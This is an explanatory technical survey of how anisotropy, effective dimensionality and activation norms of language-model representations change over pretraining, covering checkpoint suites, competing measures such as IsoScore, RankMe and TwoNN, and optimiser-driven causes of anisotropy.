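# Anisotropy, effective dimensionality and activation norms of language-model representations over pretraining

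## What is being tracked when a model's representations are followed through pretraining?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build one mainly through pretraining, which trains the network on this task over hundreds of billions of words or more. The network turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which each layer then revises. The vector for one piece of text at one layer is called a hidden representation, or activation vector. Such vectors from a few thousand texts form a cloud of points, whose shape changes greatly but not steadily over pretraining.

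Researchers follow three properties of this cloud of vectors. Anisotropy is how unevenly the cloud spreads across directions. Dimensionality is the number of directions, or coordinates, that it effectively occupies. The norm is the length of the vectors. Each property traces a curve over training, and the steps where a curve changes direction are its turning points. Most research in this field is about whether these turning points are related to what the model is learning at the time.

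### From text to vectors

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models, and nearly all of them process text from left to right. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model assigns each token a starting vector with d coordinates. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family of models for studies of this kind. In Pythia, d ranges from 512 in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest, and the number of layers ranges from 6 to 36 (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*).

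Each layer has an attention block, which brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Each block adds its output to the vector, so every token has a running total to which all the layers contribute, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities.

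In most transformers, including Pythia, a normalisation layer before each block rescales the vector to a standard size. The block receives this rescaled copy, while the residual stream itself keeps its length. If the stream is multiplied by ten just before a block, the block's output stays the same but counts for about a tenth as much in the total. In OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues moved the normalisation from the blocks' inputs to their outputs to make training more stable (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). An OLMo 2 block therefore receives the stream as it is, and the normalisation rescales what the block adds. Norm curves from Pythia and OLMo 2 thus describe two different arrangements.

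### What happens during training

Pretraining starts from random weights. At each step a Pythia model receives 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The cross-entropy loss is the average, over all these predictions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A model that spread its probability evenly over some 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, and one that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. An optimiser, usually Adam, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss.

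The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, follows a schedule. During warm-up it climbs from near zero to its peak, over 1,430 steps in Pythia (*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, 2026) and 2,000 in OLMo 2. It then declines slowly along a cosine curve towards a tenth of the peak. SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face, instead holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, a schedule that *SmolLM2 nanotron checkpoints* calls warm-up, stable, decay. Most recipes also include weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step and so counteracts their growth.

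Any of these may change a statistic's trend, so the schedule is the first thing to rule out when a trend changes. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a study of an early version of Pythia by the AI safety company Conjecture, found that several statistics changed their behaviour at around step 20,000, and suggested that the warm-up might be ending there. In the final version of Pythia, the warm-up ends more than 18,000 steps earlier. Unless the early version had a very different schedule, something else caused the changes.

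### The cloud of points

To examine a model partway through training, researchers load a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights at one step, and run N texts through it. Each text yields a point in d dimensions. They repeat this with the same texts at the next checkpoint, so that only the model differs.

Researchers have to choose which vectors represent a text. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) uses the residual-stream vector of the last token in each of 10,000 short sequences, at every layer. The last token is the natural choice because, in a left-to-right model, only it has access to the whole text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also uses last tokens, but mainly from the final layer. *The Shape of Learning*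 (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) uses Wikipedia text, splits each layer's vectors into batches of at least 4,096 and averages the results. These methods produce different sets of vectors even when applied to the same model.

The shape of a cloud of points is described by the same mathematics in two dimensions as in 5,120. Suppose a cloud has four points in a plane: (12, 6), (8, 2), (11, 3) and (9, 5). Their mean, the centre of the cloud, is (10, 4). Subtracting it from each point leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance along an axis is the average squared distance from the centre along that axis, which is 2.5 for both axes. The covariance is the average product of the two centred coordinates. It is 1.5 here, and positive because points to the right of the centre tend to lie above it. The covariance matrix is the table of these numbers, with the variances on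 the diagonal and the covariance in the other two places.

This cloud stretches along the rising diagonal, although its two variances alone would suggest that it is round. The principal directions are perpendicular axes fitted to the cloud. The first points in the direction of greatest variance, and each later one points in the direction of greatest remaining variance. The variance along a principal direction is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. In the example, the principal directions are the two diagonals, with eigenvalues of 4 for the rising one and 1 for the other. The eigenvalues add up to 5, as the two original variances do, so the rising diagonal carries 80% of the total variance.

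A cloud in d dimensions has d eigenvalues, which together are called its spectrum. If they are all equal, the cloud spreads equally in every direction, like a ball. If a few are large and the rest are close to zero, the cloud is nearly flat and varies little in most directions. However, N points can vary in at most N − 1 directions, so a sample with fewer texts than dimensions makes any cloud look flatter than it is.

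The spectrum does not show where the cloud lies relative to the origin. Seen from the origin, the four points above all lie in roughly the same direction, between 14 and 29 degrees above the horizontal axis, and they would still lie in roughly the same direction if the cloud were perfectly round about its own centre. The same happens in real models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) projected sentence vectors from one layer of Qwen3-8B-Base onto a plane and found a narrow cone well away from the origin. The word "anisotropy" is used both for a cloud that is off-centre and for one that is stretched, which causes a good deal of confusion.

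The spectrum also doesn't capture curvature. Points on a rolled-up sheet of paper occupy three dimensions, so a count based on the spectrum gives three. But their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curved surface, is two.

### Why anyone looks

Training loss is enough for many purposes, but it falls almost smoothly and may not show when a model gains an ability abruptly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast (2026)* describes a test of five small Pythia models on random sequences that repeat, where the only way to predict the second pass is to copy from the first. The advantage from copying rose from 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion tokens of training to 9.7 nats after 2.1 billion. Induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, appeared over the same interval.

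Other changes come much later. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models' accuracy on arithmetic depended on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, a correlation emerged only after step 65,000, nearly halfway through the run.

Geometry is a plausible explanation for such episodes because it also changes unevenly. In Li and colleagues' plots for OLMo 2 and Pythia, the loss declines through nearly all of training, while spectral measures of the representations fall, rise and fall again. Lee and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's representations shifts sharply near step 1,000, about when scores on language tasks begin to rise.

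That coincidence has several possible explanations. The change in shape might produce the new ability, or the reverse. The shape might change first and be an early sign of the ability without causing it. Or both might follow from a third event, such as the end of Pythia's learning-rate warm-up at step 1,430. Telling these apart requires knowing the order of events quite precisely, and the public record limits how precisely it can be known.

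### Public checkpoints and the gaps between them

Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model just to study how it changes, so most studies use checkpoints that others have saved. The most popular source is Pythia, which offers 154 checkpoints for each model: one at step 0, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. EleutherAI trained all sizes on the same data in the same order. The first release had no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, so Conjecture's curves have no points in that range. EleutherAI added the early checkpoints when it retrained the suite.

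Checkpoint spacing limits what a study can find. If a measure halved during the first hundred steps and recovered by step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints would show the dip, but a suite with checkpoints at steps 0 and 1,000 and none between would miss it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the final matrix develops, rejected several public suites for this kind of reason, including Olmo 3, which has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, and SmolLM3, which has one every 40,000 steps.

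OLMo 2's checkpoint spacing falls in between. Ai2 says it provides checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, but *Stage clarifications*, a query by Neelectric on the 7-billion-parameter model's download page, lists a few irregular early ones (steps 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900) and several apparent gaps later on. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Ai2 later repeated the first 37,000 steps with more frequent saves, according to its *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. The repeat starts from the same weights but is not an exact copy, because training on this hardware is not fully deterministic. SmolLM2-135M has the widest spacing, with a checkpoint every 240,000 steps, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M Intermediate Checkpoints*. By the first of these, the model has seen about 250 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion in Pythia's entire run.

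| Model | First checkpoint after step 0 | Tokens seen by then | Later spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | step 1 | 2.1 million | doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | step 150 | 0.6 billion | irregular at first, then mostly every 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 1B, repeated run | step 1,000 | 2.1 billion | every 1,000 to step 37,000 |
| SmolLM3 3B | step 40,000 | 94 billion | every 40,000 |
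| SmolLM2-135M | step 240,000 | 250 billion | every 240,000 |

Wide gaps between checkpoints also make gradual changes look sudden. BLOOM, a multilingual model family from the BigScience collaboration, has few checkpoints; Biderman and colleagues counted eight for the model with the fewest. In the 1.1-billion-parameter version, Holmström and colleagues measured how much representations are shared across languages. Two of their scores rose between neighbouring checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 100,000, one of them from 0.13 to 0.79, which they call an abrupt transition. At the batch size that Razzhigaev and colleagues list for this model, the interval covers about 47 billion tokens. The rise may have been abrupt or may have taken the whole interval, and the two scores may have risen at different times. The copying jump in Pythia is dated more precisely, to between steps 512 and 1,000, but these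 are also neighbouring checkpoints, so the order of events between them is unknown.

In the copying test, the jump came at 2.1 billion tokens in all five models. Pythia provides only one run for each configuration, so even with closer checkpoint spacing, the suite could not show how much that timing varies with the random seed. Biderman and colleagues considered training 25 copies with different seeds and put the cost at about 10 million dollars.

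A mid-run checkpoint also differs from a model that completed its training on the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints performed worse than the completed models. Some apparent development late in a run may therefore be an effect of the falling learning rate, so a geometric measure that changes direction late needs to be checked against the schedule just as much as one that does so early.

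## How are anisotropy and dimensionality measured, and why do the measures disagree?

To plot anisotropy or dimensionality over training, a study has to reduce each checkpoint's representation vectors to a single number. Researchers do this in many ways, and for the same model some methods give a dimension in the tens and others in the thousands.

A small example shows why the measures disagree. Eight points lie in four dimensions, two on each axis, at 3 and −3 on the first axis and at 1 and −1 on each of the others. The cloud is centred on the origin and is three times as long along the first axis as along each of the other three.

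If the centred vectors form the rows of a matrix, its singular values measure how far the cloud extends along each principal direction. Their squares, divided by the number of vectors, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In the example, the singular values are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 : 1, so the eigenvalues are in the ratio 9 : 1 : 1 : 1. The measures below don't change when the whole cloud is scaled, so they can be computed from these ratios alone.

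### Average cosine

The most common measure of anisotropy is the average pairwise cosine. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For n vectors, the measure is the average over all pairs:

average cosine = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

In the example, 4 of the 28 pairs are opposite points on the same axis and the other 24 are at right angles, so the average cosine is −0.14. A round cloud with its points at 1 and −1 on every axis would also give −0.14, so the stretching has no effect on the measure. Moving every point ten units along the second axis leaves the shape unchanged, but all eight points then lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and the average cosine rises to 0.97.

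Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argue that average cosine similarity doesn't measure anisotropy at all. They call a cloud of points isotropic when its variance is equal in every direction, wherever its centre lies. They applied six tests to several measures, using artificial clouds. Average cosine similarity passed only the test that rotating a cloud leaves the result unchanged. It indicated more and more anisotropy as an isotropic cloud moved away from the origin. For clouds centred at the origin, it indicated none, even when one direction had 75 times the variance of the other.

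Real models have large offsets. Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of the mean vector in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, ranged from −32 to 198. Using their own measure, they found no significant difference in anisotropy between early and deeper layers, whereas earlier work based on cosines had concluded that deeper layers are more anisotropic. They also got much lower average cosines than earlier studies. They suspected that sampling noise explained the gap, since they had sampled 250,000 pairs of vectors and others had used as few as 1,000.

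Their criticism is right if anisotropy means stretching. But the cloud's offset from the origin is also a real property of the vectors, and it matters when comparing texts by cosine. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) lists text retrieval among the uses that suffer when unrelated vectors have high cosines. An average cosine is best read as a measure of this offset relative to the cloud's size, and a rise in it during training doesn't show whether the spectrum has changed.

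### Measures based on the spectrum

The other measures of anisotropy, and most measures of dimensionality, start from the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, ordered from largest to smallest. The simplest is the top-eigenvalue share, λ₁ / Σλ, which is 9/12 or 0.75 in the example. Razzhigaev and colleagues use it as their main measure of anisotropy. The share depends only on the largest eigenvalue and the total, so eigenvalues of 9, 3, 0 and 0 would also give 0.75, although that cloud has no variance in two directions.

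The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², uses all the eigenvalues. It equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, so it works as a soft count of dimensions. Squaring gives the large eigenvalues most of the weight, so the ratio in the example is 144/84, or about 1.7, although the cloud extends in four directions.

Rudman and colleagues' IsoScore runs from 0, when all the variance lies along one direction, to 1, when the variance is equal in every direction. To compute it, they rescale the vector of eigenvalues to a standard length, measure its distance from a vector of equal values, and convert that distance into a fraction of the d available dimensions. The result simplifies to (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1), which gives 0.24 in the example. For a model of fixed width, IsoScore and the participation ratio therefore always rise and fall together, so reporting both adds no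 information. Every model that Rudman and colleagues tested scored below 0.18. In a model with 768 dimensions, such as the small GPT-2, that means a participation ratio below about 139.

Another approach is to count the principal directions, or principal components, needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. In the example, one component is enough for 70%, but 99% takes all four, so the same cloud can count as one-dimensional or four-dimensional depending on the threshold. Even with a high threshold, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest can keep the count low. Lee and colleagues found that, for this reason, fewer than 50 components covered 99% of the variance of shuffled text in some middle layers of Pythia-160m. A threshold of 99.9% reduced the effect.

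Effective rank avoids a threshold. It treats the eigenvalues' shares of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ, as if they were probabilities, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Like the participation ratio, it equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. It gives small eigenvalues somewhat more weight than the participation ratio does, so its value for the example is 2.3.

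The spectral decay exponent, α, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. In many real spectra λᵢ is roughly proportional to i^(−α), where i is the eigenvalue's rank. The tenth eigenvalue is then a tenth of the largest if α is 1, and a hundredth if α is 2. Researchers estimate α by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the eigenvalues against the logarithm of their rank, so the result depends on which ranks they include. In the example, fitting all four eigenvalues gives an α of about 1.6, and fitting only the last three gives 0.

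Li and colleagues report both α and effective rank, and point out that only effective rank depends on the width of the model. Two models with the same pattern of decay can therefore have very different effective ranks. For example, if α is exactly 1 at every rank, the effective rank is about 180 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and about 425 in one with 4,000.

| Measure | Formula | Example cloud | Round cloud |
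|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | mean of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs | −0.14, or 0.97 after the shift | −0.14 |
| Top-eigenvalue share | λ₁ / Σλ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 1.7 | 4 |
| IsoScore | (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1) | 0.24 | 1 |
| Components for 70% of variance | smallest k with (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / Σλ ≥ 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Components for 99% of variance | the same with 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
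| Effective rank from eigenvalues | exp(−Σ p ln p) with p = λ / Σλ | 2.3 | 4 |
| Effective rank from singular values | the same with p = σ / Σσ | 3.5 | 4 |
| Spectral decay exponent | α in λᵢ ∝ i^(−α) | 1.6 or 0, depending on the ranks | 0 |

### Two formulas called RankMe

The table has two rows for effective rank because researchers use two versions of it under the same name. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) judges image models without labelled data. Rounding errors alone can change the number of singular values above zero, so the paper instead uses a smoother formula from Roy and Vetterli (2007), which divides each singular value by their sum and takes the entropy of the results.

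Li and colleagues use the name RankMe for the entropy of the eigenvalues. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, uses it for the entropy of the singular values, as Garrido and colleagues do. Eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of singular values, and squaring widens the relative gaps between them, so the eigenvalue version is never larger. In the example, the eigenvalue version is 2.3 and the singular-value version is 3.5.

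The two versions can even move in opposite directions. Suppose further training changes the singular values from 3, 1, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 0. The eigenvalue version rises from 2.3 to 3.0, while the singular-value version falls from 3.5 to 3.0. A turning point in one curve may therefore be missing from the other. The steps at which Li and colleagues find changes in "RankMe" are not directly comparable with those Billa finds unless someone computes both versions on the same vectors.

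Garrido and colleagues also advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method, because rank is only one factor in performance. By that standard, a difference in effective rank between OLMo 2 and Pythia means little, and it is safer to study how each model's effective rank changes over pretraining.

All these measures weight a direction by its variance, which is a poor guide to how much the model needs it. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. When they kept only the ten directions of greatest variance in Pythia-1B's representations, accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.225, roughly what guessing would give. When they removed only those ten directions, accuracy was 0.849. They conclude that measures should cover the whole spectrum. The result is a strong argument against relying on the top-eigenvalue share and, to some extent, against effective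 rank. If ten directions share 99% of the variance equally and another thousand share the remaining 1%, the effective rank is only about 11.

### Intrinsic dimension and TwoNN

A spectral count can exceed the intrinsic dimension by far more than it does for a rolled-up sheet of paper. One example is a curve in 100 dimensions with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t, where t runs from 0 to 2π. If points are evenly spaced in t, the coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the effective rank is 100 and the IsoScore is 1, as for a perfect ball. But the intrinsic dimension is 1, because t alone determines each point.

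The usual estimator of intrinsic dimension for language models is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

The method assumes that points are evenly spread within the small ball of radius r₂ around each point. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The ratio μ is greater than some number m when the nearest neighbour lies within a smaller ball of radius r₂ / m. In d dimensions, volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the smaller ball takes up a fraction m^(−d) of the larger one. The probability that the ratio is at most μ is therefore

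F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The formula doesn't include the density of the points, so the method works even if density varies across the cloud, as long as it is roughly constant over the distance to the second neighbour. The formula also implies that d is approximately 1 divided by the mean of ln μ. If the mean is 0.05, the intrinsic dimension is about 20.

Facco and colleagues instead sort the observed ratios to estimate F, plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, and take the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin as d. They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because isolated points can ruin the fit. For 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the top tenth. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that sets F to one half, so that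 d equals ln 2 divided by the logarithm of the median ratio.

Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Such accuracy depends on having enough points. On the winding curve above, 10,000 points would be so close together that nearly every point's two nearest neighbours would lie beside it on the curve. With only a few dozen points, many of the nearest neighbours would lie on other bends, and the estimate would be well above 1.

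### Opposite answers from the same model

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of dimension in seven Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. For each layer, they computed TwoNN and the number of principal components that cover 99% of the variance, and averaged each over the layers. TwoNN stayed in the tens at every model size, while the number of components grew in proportion to the model's width. Each extra dimension of width added 0.81 components on the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and 0.46 on short sentences from an artificial grammar.

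On the Pile, the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension rose by 0.0017 for each extra dimension of width, a small but statistically significant trend. Between widths of 512 and 5,120, that adds about 8 to the estimate, which is noticeable for a quantity in the tens but far smaller than the increase of about 3,700 in the number of components.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models spread their representations through more linear directions but keep them near a surface of about the same dimension. The TwoNN result supports the claim about the surface. The claim about linear directions is less certain, because a 99% threshold counts many directions that each have very little variance. If part of the spectrum is a long tail of small, nearly equal eigenvalues, a wider model will have a longer tail and a higher count, whether or not it uses the extra directions.

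Changing the text gives clearer evidence that the measures capture different things. The artificial grammar has 12 slots, each with its own list of 50 words. Lee and colleagues either filled the slots independently or tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left 12, 6, 4 or 3 free choices per sentence. In trained models, both kinds of dimension rose with the number of free choices. Shuffling the words in each sentence, however, lowered the TwoNN estimate and raised the number of components. The number of components also closely followed the compressed size of the sentences under gzip, a standard file-compression program, but the TwoNN estimate didn't.

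They argue from this that linear dimension reflects the surface variety of the text and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. The opposite effects of shuffling are hard to explain if both measures approximate a single true dimension. The link with meaning is more speculative, because shuffled sentences are also unlike anything the model saw in training, and that alone might lower the TwoNN estimate. TwoNN also does not literally count the free choices, since the intrinsic dimensions for sentences with 12 choices and sentences with 3 differed by about 25 rather than 9.

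A strongly stretched cloud should have a participation ratio below its TwoNN estimate. For example, a dense cloud with the proportions of the worked example fills four dimensions, so its intrinsic dimension is 4, but its participation ratio is 1.7. Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio but didn't interpret it because it was lower than TwoNN, and the intrinsic dimension of a surface can't exceed the number of linear dimensions that contain it. That limit doesn't apply to the participation ratio, which isn't a count of those linear dimensions.

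### Where TwoNN goes wrong

TwoNN becomes less reliable as the dimension rises. A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 65% farther away than its nearest in two dimensions, 5% farther in 20 dimensions and 1% farther in 100, so tiny distortions in the distances have a large effect on the estimate. Neighbours are also farther apart in high dimensions, which makes it less likely that the points around them are evenly spread, as TwoNN assumes.

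Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN in up to 20 dimensions. Its estimates approached the true value more slowly as the dimension rose, and they were too high for cubes and bell-shaped clouds, which Facco and colleagues attribute to the clouds' boundaries. Rudman and colleagues found the opposite error in a related nearest-neighbour estimator, which underestimated the dimension of round clouds by more as the true dimension rose. The direction of the error seems to depend on the estimator and the shape of the cloud, so no standard correction exists. Lee and colleagues got nearly identical results from the two estimators on Pythia, but both assume evenly spread neighbours and would be less accurate if that assumption failed. Estimates above about 20 are better treated as an index than as a count of coordinates.

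The estimate also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, they got the correct answer, 2. With larger samples, the neighbours were so close together that noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range where the estimate stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) offers an alternative called Gride, which uses the ratio of distances to more remote neighbours and is less sensitive to noise. Either method would help with training curves, because TwoNN estimates on a fixed number of texts could fall between two checkpoints if the noise in the vectors shrank, even if the underlying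 surface stayed the same.

All of this assumes that there is a smooth surface to measure. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this on the starting vectors that four models assign to their tokens. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a given distance of it. On a smooth surface of dimension d, that count grows as the d-th power of the distance, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance gives a straight line with slope d. A significant change in slope suggests that the surface is either not smooth at that point or very sharply curved there.

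In each of the four models, some tokens failed the test. In Pythia-6.9B, 54 of the 50,254 tokens failed, or about one in a thousand, and most of these were word fragments that mean little on their own. Passing the test doesn't prove that the surface is smooth, however, and estimated local dimension varies much more than this low failure rate suggests. At short distances, a quarter of Pythia's tokens have a local dimension of about 2 or less and another quarter have one of about 235 or more, with a median of 108. At longer distances the median is 5. A single estimate for the whole cloud therefore averages over regions with very different local dimensions.

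Most studies of training measure hidden representations deeper in the network rather than these starting vectors. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the starting vectors carry through to the output of a typical transformer, and their estimates suggest that Pythia-6.9B meets those conditions. No one has applied the same test to hidden representations at successive checkpoints. Bernas and colleagues accept the result and assume only that small neighbourhoods lie near a smooth surface, whose dimension may vary from place to place. TwoNN fits this assumption because it uses only close neighbours, but its estimate is then an average over many local dimensions.

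### Choices made before the formula

Two studies can apply the same formula to the same checkpoint and get different values. One reason is centring, which means subtracting the mean vector before computing the spectrum. Li and colleagues and Razzhigaev and colleagues do this, while Garrido and colleagues write their formula without a centring step, and Billa adopts that formula. In the worked example after the shift, leaving out the centring raises the top share from 0.75 to 0.97 and cuts the eigenvalue-based effective rank from 2.3 to 1.15. The leading direction is then the direction of the mean. Centring doesn't affect TwoNN, because moving all the points together doesn't change the distances between them.

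The choice of tokens also matters because taking every token, rather than only the last one in each text, gives many vectors from the same passage. These vectors may resemble one another and so become each other's nearest neighbours. Razzhigaev and colleagues shuffle the vectors before dividing them into batches for TwoNN, to limit this effect.

Measurements over every token usually include the first one, which in many models has a massive activation, a coordinate hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. Suppose each text has 512 tokens, and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the others and always points the same way. The first tokens then contribute so much variance that the top-eigenvalue share is about 0.95, however the other vectors are distributed. Studies that use only the last tokens of long texts avoid this problem.

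Results also differ between layers. In the trained left-to-right models that Razzhigaev and colleagues examined, the top-eigenvalue share was highest in the middle layers and lower towards both ends, so measuring only the final layer misses the peak. Within a layer, researchers can measure either the residual stream or the output that one block adds to it. Suppose an MLP block's output has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and the stream has a variance of 10,000 in one of them before the output is added. The output has an effective rank of 100, but if the two are uncorrelated, their sum has an effective rank of 1.1. A block could therefore change completely during training without visibly affecting the stream's spectrum.

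The input text determines which directions can vary. Li and colleagues use general web text. Billa computes a separate effective rank for each task, using only that task's prompts, on the grounds that an overall figure would hide changes specific to one task. The task-specific values describe how a model separates, for example, one addition problem from another. They can fall while the spread over general text rises, without contradiction.

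No spectral count can exceed the number of texts, N, or N − 1 if the representations are centred. Li and colleagues use 15,000 sequences, and Garrido and colleagues found 25,600 samples enough for a highly accurate estimate in their image models. Billa uses 200 examples per task in small purpose-built models, and between 16 and 200 per prompt set in Pythia. Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 dimensions, but its effective rank on the 26 logic prompts can't exceed 26. With so few prompts, a fall to a very low value would still be visible, but a large expansion would look like a plateau, and the step at which the curve levelled off might depend on the number of prompts.

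A sample can give misleading estimates even when it has nearly as many points as the model has dimensions. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) describes this problem for IsoScore with 700 points in 768 dimensions. It makes the estimate far more stable by blending the small sample's covariance matrix with one computed from 250,000 points. Because the covariance changes as the model trains, the method recomputes the larger sample's matrix after every pass through the training data. A study of checkpoints would likewise need a new reference sample for each checkpoint.

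## Does anisotropy grow during pretraining, and what makes it grow?

Early work on anisotropy studied fully trained models. Mu and Viswanath (2018) observed that trained word vectors share a dominant mean direction and a few leading principal components. Gao et al. (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found that most tokens' starting vectors, or embeddings, ended up in a narrow cone, especially after training on large datasets. Their models used weight tying, in which a single matrix holds both the embeddings and the output vectors that score each possible next token. Ethayarajh (2019) studied the vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 compute for words in context, and found that unrelated words had high cosine similarity and that no layer was isotropic.

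Because a finished model alone can't show when or why this crowding arose, researchers use checkpoints saved during pretraining to study the timing. The best evidence about causes comes from changing one part of the training recipe and keeping the rest the same.

### Growth followed by a plateau

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the top-eigenvalue share at every layer of BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B across successive checkpoints. Their input text came from enwik8, a 100-million-byte extract of English Wikipedia. The share grew and then levelled off in both models, but the researchers don't say when the plateau began.

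They also compared fully trained decoders, which read a text from left to right, with encoders, which read it in both directions at once. In every decoder they examined, including OPT, Llama 2, GPT-2 and Falcon, the share peaks in the middle layers, which gives it a bell-shaped profile over depth. The share varies much less with depth in encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa. Massive activations may account for part of the decoders' peak.

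Because Razzhigaev and colleagues centred their vectors, the growth they found is a stretching of the cloud. Its offset from the origin grows too. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and tracked the ratio

R = length of the mean vector / root-mean-square length of the vectors

R is 0 if the vectors average to zero and 1 if they are all identical. If they all have the same length, their average cosine is approximately R². In the Qwen3 model, R generally rose over training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The mean vector also stayed almost parallel to the leading singular direction. This is limited evidence about how the vectors are spread around their mean, because Cao and colleagues didn't centre them, and a large enough mean becomes the leading direction whatever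 the spread.

Offset and stretching need not occur together. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. But at the layers they examined, covering 98% of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT-6.7B and two in Qwen3-8B. An explanation of one kind of anisotropy may therefore not explain the other.

### Rare tokens and the optimiser

The oldest explanation concerns how training treats rare tokens. To score token i as the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final hidden vector h with that token's output vector eᵢ, and then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. The gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ is

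(pᵢ − yᵢ) h

where yᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for the others. Training moves each vector against its gradient, so the correct token's vector moves towards h and all the others move away from it. A rare token is hardly ever correct, and nearly every step pushes its vector away from the current h. If the hidden vectors have a direction in common, the rare tokens all drift the opposite way. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) called this the common enemy effect.

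*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the yᵢ, so the gradients for the whole vocabulary sum to zero. Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Their vectors move by amounts proportional to +0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, which sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change the mean of the vectors.

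The updates no longer cancel under Adam, because it divides each one by the square root of the second moment, a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's second moment is roughly proportional to its frequency, so rare tokens have small divisors and get large updates. If the first token in the example is 100 times as common as each of the others, their updates become ten times larger relative to its own. The sum is then (0.3 − 2 − 1)h = −2.7h, and the mean moves away from h.

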